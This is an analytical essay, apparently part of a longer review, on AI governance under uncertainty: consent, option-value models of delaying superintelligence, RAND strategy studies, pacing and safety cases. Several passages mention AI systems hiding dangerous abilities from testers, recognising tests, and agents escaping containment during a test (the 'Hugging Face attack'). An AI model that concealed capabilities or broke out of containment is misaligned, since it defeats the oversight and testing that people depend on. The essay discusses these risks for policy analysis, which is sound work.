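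Casper and colleagues therefore separate rules about what developers may build from rules about how they work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is the second. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a ban. But limited knowledge is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because those duties produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

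This removes much of the dispute with Bommasani and colleagues, who also want more disclosure. Companies would have to supply information, and governments would still need evidence before imposing a ban. The compromise works only if governments get the information in time to act. If dangerous abilities appeared suddenly, or a model hid them from its testers, governments might not have enough evidence to step in before a disaster, even if companies reported well.

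### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

Even a company convinced its system was safe would be taking a risk on behalf of people who had no say. Scher and colleagues recall that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, and his company continues to develop frontier AI. The Statement's second condition, public support, addresses the public's lack of a say. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute complains that no developer has asked humanity whether it agrees.

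A surgeon tells a patient the known risks, and the patient can refuse. Nobody can say what the risks of superintelligence are, and people who refuse it would face them anyway. Many people have had no part in the discussion. Casper and Mindermann cite estimates that 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI and 3.7 billion don't use the internet.

Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, since a single person could veto any project. Drivers and power stations endanger bystanders who never agreed to the risk. Societies tolerate this partly because governments that answer to the public set limits, injured people can claim compensation, and most people share the benefits. But after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate, and no government answers to the whole world. A ban also affects people without their consent, including patients who might have lived if AI had found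 a treatment. People have long disagreed about whether withholding a possible cure is morally as serious as imposing a possible catastrophe.

Polls are a weak substitute for consent. Hardin reports that in a survey the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that doesn't follow, because the 95% include anyone who was undecided or wanted some regulation. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population. Public support isn't evidence of safety either, so the Statement requires scientific consensus as well.

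In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that national leaders have special duties to their own citizens but also a duty to prevent grave harm to people in any country. In her view, the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies a leader may consider, and leaders may favour their own citizens only within that limit. Economic advantage would then not justify risking everyone's survival. The limit is harder to apply when a leader sincerely believes that a less careful rival will build superintelligence anyway, because holding back might then put everyone in greater danger.

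## When is it better to wait and learn?

A government that doesn't know whether people could control a superhuman system can put off its decision until it learns more. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when such a delay is worthwhile, and several have recently applied their models to AI. Waiting for years is better in some of these models and launching early is better in others, mainly because the models are built on different assumptions about what people would learn by waiting and what they would lose.

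### A worked decision

Suppose that building a superhuman system is worth 100 to the world if people can control it and −1,000 if they can't, while never building it is worth 0. The government deciding whether to build it thinks there is a 95% chance that people can control it. These numbers are invented only to show what the answer depends on.

Building now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 on average. Suppose that the government can also wait, at a cost of 5, and that by the end of the wait it will know whether the system is controllable. It then builds the system only if it is, so waiting is worth

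0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 − 5 = 90.

Waiting is worth twice as much as building now, even though the government will probably build the same system in the end. The gain comes from the 5% of cases in which the government discovers the danger in time and avoids losing 1,000. Avoiding that loss is worth 50 on average, so waiting is the better choice unless the losses from the delay exceed 50. If the government learned nothing by waiting, it would build anyway, and waiting would be worth 40, which is 5 less than building now.

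People who disagree about the probability of danger can still agree on waiting. With these payoffs, waiting is best whenever the chance of losing control is between 0.5% and 95%, so someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should both wait. A sceptic who puts it at 0.12% should build now, because at that probability even a small loss from waiting outweighs the danger.

### If a rival might build first

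Now suppose that a rival may build the system while the government waits, with probability s, and that the results are the same for everyone whoever builds it. If the rival does build, the government gets the average result of building now, 45, and has also paid 5 for waiting. Waiting is then worth

90 × (1 − s) + 40 × s = 90 − 50s.

This is more than 45 as long as s is below 0.9. Even a government that expects its rival to build first would usually do better to wait, because it gains nothing extra by being first.

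Waiting is less attractive if the winner keeps the benefits. Suppose whoever builds a controllable system gets the whole benefit of 100 and the others get nothing, while everyone still loses 1,000 if control fails. A government that waits while its rival builds can expect −55. If s is the chance that the rival builds during the wait, waiting is worth 90 − 145s, which is better than building now only if s is below 31%. Two governments in this position could both wait or both race, depending on how much each trusts the other.

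The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China more pessimistically. In the model's simplest version, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Decisive new weapons and the chance of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

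### Rules that don't use probabilities

A government without probabilities it trusts can't calculate these averages. It could instead compare the worst outcome of each choice, or compare regrets. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Choice | If people can control the system | If they can't | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
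|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait | 95 | −5 | −5 | 5 |

Under the worst-case rule, a government would never build, because waiting might end in a loss of 5. It would give up a likely gain of 95 to avoid that loss. Under the regret rule, it would wait, because waiting can never leave it more than 5 short of the best result.

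The regret rule depends on learning too. If the government learned nothing by waiting and then built the system, its regret could reach 1,005, and never building would be the best choice under the rule. Neither the regret rule nor the worst-case rule accounts for how likely a disaster is, so both give sensible results only if people choose a sensible list of outcomes.

### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why waiting can be valuable. Developers who leave a wilderness alone can still build on it later, but nobody can restore it once it is gone. A planner who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving ignores the chance to use later information, and so builds too readily. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

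Economists call the missing amount option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the worked example it is 50. A government that compared only building now with never building would overlook this value and choose to build. The argument doesn't assume an aversion to risk, because the government in the example judges each option by its average outcome.

Waiting has option value only if people can't easily undo the harm. Suppose they could regain control of the system, so that a failure meant a loss of 50 rather than 1,000. Building now would then be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5, slightly more than waiting. With these odds, giving up 5 to wait is worthwhile only if a failure would mean a loss of more than 100.

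Delay can also have permanent effects. A patient who dies during a pause can't benefit from a later cure, and a temporary ban might be impossible to lift. By the same reasoning, keeping open the option of building such AI also has value.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, different sectors of the economy adopt a new technology while society learns about its risks. It is usually best to adopt slowly at first and faster once people know more.

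The model also implies, surprisingly, that if the technology could do great damage, and the damage grows in proportion to its productivity, society should adopt it more slowly when it is improving faster. Mistakes with a more productive technology do more damage, so it is worth learning more before relying on it. Similarly, doubling both the gain and the loss in the worked example would raise the maximum value of waiting from 50 to 100.

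Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption about damage by arguing that more capable AI would make both misuse and existential threats worse. The case for slow adoption weakens if the damage is small, doesn't grow with capability or is easy to reverse. Their model also suggests that companies left to themselves would adopt AI too fast, because they don't bear all the harm they cause. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour slower deployment, with a tax on the technology and restrictions in particular sectors.

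*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn. If they discover harms only by using AI, delay postpones the discovery. This favors faster adoption, especially if people can withdraw the technology afterwards. Gans points out that economists more often worry that people adopt inventions too slowly, whereas supporters of an AI pause think adoption is too fast.

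The worked example can show when this holds. Suppose that only use can reveal whether the system is controllable, so waiting is worth just 40. The government could try the system on a scale where failure would cause a loss of 100, and expand its use only if the trial succeeds. Even ignoring any benefits during the trial, this is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90.

The trial's advantage over building now depends on being able to end it. If a system that escaped control in a small trial could do the full damage of 1,000, the trial would be worth 45, no more than building now. Gans's argument therefore applies better to biased hiring software than to loss of control. The Hugging Face attack falls between the two, because OpenAI learned a great deal from limited damage but had failed to contain the agents.

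### How much danger is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones leaves learning aside and asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for higher incomes. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and kills everyone with probability δ. Another year is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans v is about 6, because they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

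With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, using the AI is worthwhile at first, because 10% is more than 1% × 6, or 6%. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from extra income, so v rises. They should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should never start, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than the 10% growth. Jones says he made up both risk figures, yet whether people should use the AI at all depends on which one is right.

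How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

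The difference is so large because wellbeing has an upper limit when γ is 2. In Jones's units, wellbeing is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite income. Few people would accept a large chance of death for so small an improvement.

A fuller version of the model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble at the start. It also allows AI to halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones calculates the largest risk of extinction worth taking:

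| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Income becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer life has a larger effect than infinite wealth on how much extinction risk people would accept. Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life offset the danger directly, because both affect the chance of being alive. Caring more about the future makes people more cautious if lifespans stay the same, since extinction would destroy more of what they value. But if AI lengthens lives, that concern can lead them to accept a risk of over 90%, because later generations would live longer too.

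Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider the first worse, and they should accept less risk than he calculates. He acknowledges that it may be better to delay until safety research has lowered the danger. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to cover such pauses. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

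### Losses without limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the average loss from an uncertain disaster can be infinite. Suppose that a disaster ten times as large is always only five times less likely. Each tenfold step in size then adds twice as much to the average loss as the step before, so the total has no limit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then justify paying almost anything for protection. William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that this happens only if the probabilities shrink slowly enough and the value of avoiding ruin rises without limit. People don't act as if that value were unlimited, since they don't spend everything they have to remove tiny risks. The loss from AI has a limit if we count only the roughly eight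 billion people alive today, but it may have none if we count all possible future generations. Unlimited benefits can also justify recklessness. In Jones's model, when γ is 1 or less, infinite income is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result he finds unappealing.

### Paying to reduce the danger

Governments can also pay for safety research while development continues. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates the value of this spending, assuming that advanced AI is coming. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5–10% of income a year, provided the money could remove the whole risk. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4%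 of a year's output to limit the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

Jones then allows for spending that only partly works. In his main case, the risk over ten years is 1%. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter. He calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of its output every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of output. It is at least 1% in about two-thirds of them and zero in a third, mostly because the danger is small or money does little to reduce it.

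These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on a life. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model appears to count ten years of lost consumption as only one. If it counted all ten, his main case would justify no spending.

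Jones's basic method still gives a useful threshold. Spending 1% of American output for one year costs about $850 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points. Any value placed on future generations would lower that threshold. But nobody knows how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure for the right amount.

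### The people who die during a delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest economic case against a long wait. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a controllable superintelligence would cure ageing and let people live for 1,400 years on average. Without it, they have about 40 years left. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that everyone dies, a launch lengthens the average life as long as

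(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%.

This result depends mainly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The result also depends on counting only people alive now. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that counting only them is correct. He showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction.

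When Bostrom lets people wait for safety research, much shorter delays than a permanent ban look best, but they are often longer than zero. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for different starting risks:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
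| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety research makes no progress, because waiting brings nothing, and when progress is very fast, because the research is soon done. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the share of people who would die in that year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, so this system is barely worth delaying.

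That death rate is too high for the next few years. Bostrom assumes people have an average of 40 years left to live and gives everyone, whatever their age, a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But about 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the people alive. At a rate close to that, the same calculation gives a delay of about a decade for this system, compared with eight months in the table.

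Bostrom advises developers to build such a system quickly and deploy it slowly, because he thinks the best time for a pause is after the system is built but before it is widely deployed. He assumes that safety research would progress fastest then, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help with the research. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause ranges from zero to 16 months across his eight scenarios. This plan works only if developers can keep the finished system contained while they study it, but the Hugging Face agents broke out during a test.

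He also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly. The best plan in that case is to choose the launch date based on the results. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because a run of good results makes further delay unnecessary, but slightly raises the average risk. Testing helps in these ways only if developers are willing to act on bad results.

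Old and sick people lose more from a delay than healthy young people do, so they have more reason to want an early launch. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful for both groups. Leaders may also have their own reasons to hurry. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be best for humanity. Sharing safety techniques with such actors may therefore not always reduce the danger, since they might respond by launching sooner.

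A badly planned pause could also make things worse. Bostrom warns that if chips and methods kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. He concludes that his calculations don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### What decides the matter for AI

The hardest thing to estimate is how much people would learn during a delay. In the worked example, even an imperfect test can make waiting the better choice. If the test passes every safe system and catches a share d of the dangerous ones, waiting is worth 40 + 50d, which beats building now if d is above 10%. If it also wrongly rejects one safe system in ten, it has to catch at least 29% of the dangerous ones. Those requirements are modest, but d could be close to zero if a system recognised the test.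 People would also learn little if nobody used the delay to study control, or if its rules forbade work on the systems they most need to understand.

It is easier to set an upper limit on the number of lives lost by waiting. Even if superintelligence prevented every death from the day of its launch, about 0.75% of people would die because of a one-year delay. Counting only the lives of people alive at the time, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Fewer people would die because of the delay if superintelligence prevented only some deaths, though waiting would also prolong poverty and illness that it might have relieved.

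People can undo the harm from some uses of AI but not others. A bank can reasonably learn by using a loan program, because if the program proves faulty the bank can withdraw it and compensate customers, but nobody could reverse an extinction. Dependence on AI is harder to classify because it becomes more difficult to reverse as it grows.

Rivals limit how long one country can usefully wait. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance that someone else builds first exceeds 90%, or 31% if the winner keeps the benefits. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months, so if the United States paused alone for longer than that, the chance could rise above either threshold. The United States would then have reason to keep waiting only if it were fairly confident that China was waiting too.

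## Which policies hold up whichever view is right?

A government may not know how dangerous superhuman AI would be, how soon it will arrive or whether rivals would also delay building it. The government can still look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well under many views of the future, even if it is best under none. Similarly, a farmer who can't predict the rain plants several crops, giving up the best possible harvest to avoid losing everything.

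### Testing policies against many futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, who defined deep uncertainty in 2003, also developed a method for making decisions under it. Planners usually start with the most likely future and choose the policy that suits it best. Robust decision-making starts with the policies and looks for futures in which they fail:

1. List the possible policies and decide what would count as an acceptable result.
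2. Describe many possible futures, including some that only a minority of experts expect.
3. Work out how each policy does in each future, usually with a computer model.
4. Find out what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
5. Change the policy to deal with that weakness and test it again.

In *Preparing for an Uncertain Future Climate in the Inland Empire* (2008), Groves, Lempert and colleagues tested a Southern California water agency's long-term plan in this way. The plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency's managers could watch for those three changes, and save or store more water if they occurred, without having to agree on a forecast.

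Nobody has an equally good model of AI, but invented numbers can show how the method works. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units. In a mild world its probability is 0.12%, the sceptics' figure in the 2023 debate. In a dangerous world it is 20%, the worried experts' figure. Reporting duties cause a loss of 0.1 units and remove a tenth of the risk. A halt causes a loss of 100 units and removes four-fifths of the risk. A conditional policy starts with reporting and adds a halt only if the reports reveal the danger in time, which happens half the time in the dangerous world and never in the mild one.

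| Policy | Average loss in the mild world | Average loss in the dangerous world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.2 | 200 | 60 |
| Reporting only | 1.2 | 180.1 | 40.1 |
| Halt now | 100.2 | 140 | 99.1 |
| Reporting, then a halt if there is a warning | 1.2 | 160.1 | 20.1 |

The conditional policy comes closest to the best result across both worlds, but it depends on warnings. If the reports never revealed the danger in time, it would do no better than reporting alone. A false alarm in one of every ten mild worlds would also raise the average loss across all mild worlds by about 10.

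Policy researchers often recommend "no-regret" measures, which are worth taking whatever happens. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, suggest several as a foundation for American policy. Reporting fits that description here, since it is slightly better than doing nothing even in the mild world. But it is a poor substitute for more expensive measures, because a government that stopped at reporting would have a regret of 40 in the dangerous world.

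### Five questions behind American strategy

RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) compares seven possible American strategies for superintelligence and finds that each relies on unresolved assumptions. The strategies depend on five main uncertainties, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises:

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
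| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and using it is more attractive | Restrain it, suppress it or protect people by other means |
| Can countries restrain AI development together? | Cooperative limits are possible | Limits require coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | No country can dictate terms to the rest |
| Can governments suppress AI programmes at home or abroad? | Threats may deter a rival | Rivals can press ahead while others hold back |

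Dominance, in which the United States leads and holds others back, requires a decisive lead. A global moratorium requires countries to cooperate or to force others to comply. Deterrence, in which the United States would halt its own frontier development and destroy foreign programmes if necessary, works only if those programmes can be suppressed. Acceleration, which relies on markets and rapid trial and error to produce safety, makes sense only if the danger is distant or people would be in more danger without advanced AI.

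The other strategies are to develop superintelligence jointly with countries including China, to prepare through voluntary commitments and incident reporting, and, if everything else fails, to build self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI. The five questions, each answered yes or no, describe 32 possible worlds. Joint development needs both coexistence and restraint, and those two assumptions rule out 24 of the worlds. The eight that remain don't amount to a one-in-four chance of success, because some worlds are more likely than others.

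RAND recommends keeping several strategies available, because committing too early or too late closes off options. It would have the United States invest in AI safety, tools to verify agreements, monitoring of computing power, stronger security institutions and emergency plans. But RAND wants to secure American advantage as well as humanity's survival, and a rival could see preparations for one goal as a threat to the other.

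Jim Mitre describes a similar conflict in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A crash programme to build AGI could keep the United States ahead but push China into a more dangerous race. A moratorium could prevent an American system from escaping but let another country take the lead. The objection about losing the lead is much weaker if China also joins the moratorium and both sides can verify it.

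Experts also disagree about whether threats would work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurances and resilience to threats of preventive war. Deterrence fails if a rival can hide its project or doesn't believe the threat, and it might start a war if a country wrongly concludes that its rival is about to achieve dominance.

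### Building the ability to regulate

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make four assumptions:

* There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
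* Nobody knows what such AI could do, what risks and benefits it would bring, or how best to manage them.
* A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
* Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

If the first assumption is wrong, governments will have wasted some money but done little damage. If the second is wrong because the danger is already clear and extreme, preparation will not be enough. The argument also holds only if governments have enough time between the first clear warning and the disaster to use what they have built.

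Winter and Bullock call their proposal radical because they would spend almost without limit on it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could still be worth its cost. That is true on average if success would be worth more than 20 times the cost and the measure does no harm. But money and skilled staff are both scarce, and a badly designed measure could cause harm as well as waste resources.

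Their first priority is for companies to publish the information they can safely disclose and report sensitive details to a government office. They also want independent audits and legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when no company has broken a law. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned American reporting proposal would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. That understates the work, because someone has to produce the test results and security information in the email.

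Winter and Bullock think rules should be easy to update. The Californian bill vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for its base version. A regulator could adjust such a threshold faster than a legislature could pass another law, but allowing this gives unelected officials more power. Winter and Bullock accept that drawback and suggest limiting the regulator's remit and putting it under political supervision.

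They prefer this approach to strict precaution partly because governments have often misjudged new technologies. For example, a 1992 American law on home taping soon became mostly obsolete as personal computers spread. They also argue that people who favour stricter rules should support this approach in the meantime, since a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

A government could acquire these abilities and still fail to use them. For example, an agency might hesitate to order a halt that would cost an important company billions of dollars.

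### Deciding in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective step if a stated capability or warning sign appears. For example, a developer could promise to move all research on a model to an isolated network once the model can break into well-defended systems without help. People who disagree about whether models will gain that ability can still agree on what to do if they do. Someone who expects progress to stall will expect the promise to place little burden on the developer.

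*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes triggers for public institutions. Specified capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or a suspension. The proposal should work whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates, but nobody has tested it in practice.

The trigger for regulatory action has to be set well below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. By one reported estimate, the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it can grow 3.2-fold between tests held six months apart, and 5.7-fold if the regulator then needs three months to act. The trigger therefore has to be below a fifth of the dangerous level. If progress became ten times as fast, the same nine months would contain 25 doublings. No practical safety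 margin would be large enough, so continuous monitoring and automatic limits would be necessary.

The promise also has to specify who decides whether the sign has appeared, because a company that would lose money by stopping has a reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor. One remedy is to pause work by default when an outside evaluator reports the sign, and to restart it only if somebody takes responsibility for approving the restart. This makes inaction safer but false alarms more disruptive.

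A safety case can set the condition for restarting. *Safety Cases* describes four kinds of argument a developer could make:

* The system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
* The system might be capable of it, but outside controls would prevent it.
* The system could cause one despite the controls but can be trusted not to.
* Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

The first argument is the simplest, but it stops working as capabilities grow. The second depends on barriers that a more capable system may be able to break. The third is hard to support if the system can recognise tests, and the fourth is open to the circularity objection. If people can control such systems easily, safety cases would take some time and paperwork. If present methods cannot control them, requiring safety cases would amount to a ban, as other duties to prove safety would.

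### Slowing down on purpose

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier AI is developed, without necessarily stopping it. Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to do this as part of a response to a possible intelligence explosion. Their proposals fall into three groups. Governments would first learn more about automated AI research, through regular reports and auditors placed inside companies. The reports would cover how much research is automated, how fast AI is improving, how companies divide their research budgets and whether AI makes important research decisions.

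The second group would let governments steer or limit the process. It includes safety requirements for continued development, isolated computer networks, monitoring of high-stakes experiments with a way to shut them down, and a speed limit on capabilities. Countries would also prepare agreements to slow down together and develop tools to verify compliance. The third group would prepare society with emergency plans and give citizens and public bodies the means to detect and contest harmful or unlawful uses of AI.

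The safety organisation Apollo Research also wants companies to report how much of their research AI has taken over, according to *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The speed limit is harder to put in place. Mowshowitz notes that Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks people will lose control on the current path, and that Barak's own plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or implement. Such a cap needs a test that can measure the best models, and in May METR's test could no longer do so reliably.

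*Pacing the Frontier, a Framework & Research Agenda* (2026), which Clark summarises, examines what a government could limit. Chips and researchers are rival goods, meaning that when one company uses them, another can't. Regulators can monitor, tax or redirect them. Trained models and algorithms are non-rival goods, which people can copy cheaply, so controlling them is far harder. The agenda's questions cover the whole life of an intervention:

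* **Before it starts.** Who watches for warning signs, and whom do they tell?
* **At the trigger.** Who has the authority to act, and how much error is acceptable for the sake of speed?
* **While it lasts.** How do outsiders verify compliance, and is anyone using the time to fix the problem?
* **At the end.** How can people tell that the intervention has worked?

OpenAI had no good answers to several of these questions before the Hugging Face attack. Its staff let a test continue after an alarm and later restarted it before they had closed every route to the internet.

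Opponents of pacing can argue that it would be hard to end. A government might never lift a mistaken limit, as some critics believe happened with nuclear power. A halt could also end in the sudden advance that Bostrom warns of. Suppose a two-year halt covered only large training runs, while each year companies still multiplied their total number of chips by 2.5 and cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third. By the end, they could train with the equivalent of about 56 times as much computing power as at the start (2.5² × 3²). Progress would probably slow during a halt, so this is an upper estimate, but it shows why the halt might have to be lifted gradually.

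Another argument against pacing is that a later intervention could be more precise, because better AI could help design and enforce it. Supporters of pacing answer that AI progress is unpredictable and that competition can leave everyone worse off. For example, each government might hand military decisions to AI because it expects its rivals to do so. A more precise intervention would come too late if this had already happened.

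Agreements between rivals also get harder to enforce as AGI approaches. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches this conclusion with a model in which two states first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. In a simplified version, suppose that cheating brings a one-off gain of 10, cooperation is worth 2 a year, and getting caught ends the cooperation. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the expected penalty is 1 for every year of cooperation that remains, so ten remaining years are enough to deter cheating. If both sides expect AGI in three years, the expected penalty is only 3, and even perfect inspections would raise it to 6, which is still less than the gain of 10.

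Fear of catastrophe can also deter some cheating in the RAND model, because a state that cheated would share the danger. But a state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. RAND therefore treats domestic registers of computing power, inspections and incident reports as preparation for international restraint. It also recommends linking benefits after AGI arrives to good conduct beforehand, so that cheating still carries a penalty.

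### Helping society withstand shocks

RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) proposes resilience as the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so strongly about the future. Resilience is the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a similar approach in *AI as Normal Technology*. They want better defences against attacks, more monitoring of how AI is used and stronger public institutions, all of which would also help against dangers unrelated to AI.

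They also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would reduce resilience, because many users would then depend on the same few systems and a single fault could affect them all. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. Which consideration matters more depends partly on whether defenders or attackers gain more from wide access.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that even a small advantage in resilience could become decisive over time. If AI added 5% a year to the output of two countries, but accidents cost one of them 1% a year and the other 2%, the more resilient country's output would be about a third larger after 30 years. Even a government that wants to win the race therefore has a reason to invest in safety. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger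 and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience without any limit on the pace of AI development.

Practicing for a crisis can reveal gaps in preparation. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 crisis games held between June 2025 and February 2026, in which players responded to five scenarios where AI advanced too fast for governments to keep up. The players' recommendations show what they thought they would need in such a crisis, though a game can't show whether those measures would work. Practice can prepare a hospital to work without its AI system for a week, but no amount of resilience would let humanity recover from extinction.

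Reporting and monitoring appeal to people with very different expectations of AI. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several people who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research rapidly leads to superintelligence. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that transparency, audits and reporting are useful. They also agreed that governments should be able to track the industry and watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

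The agreement was mostly about finding out what is happening. AI 2040's *Plan A*, by some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, goes much further and describes how humanity could delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research would become public, dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders, and countries would deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Narayanan and Kapoor have warned that drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

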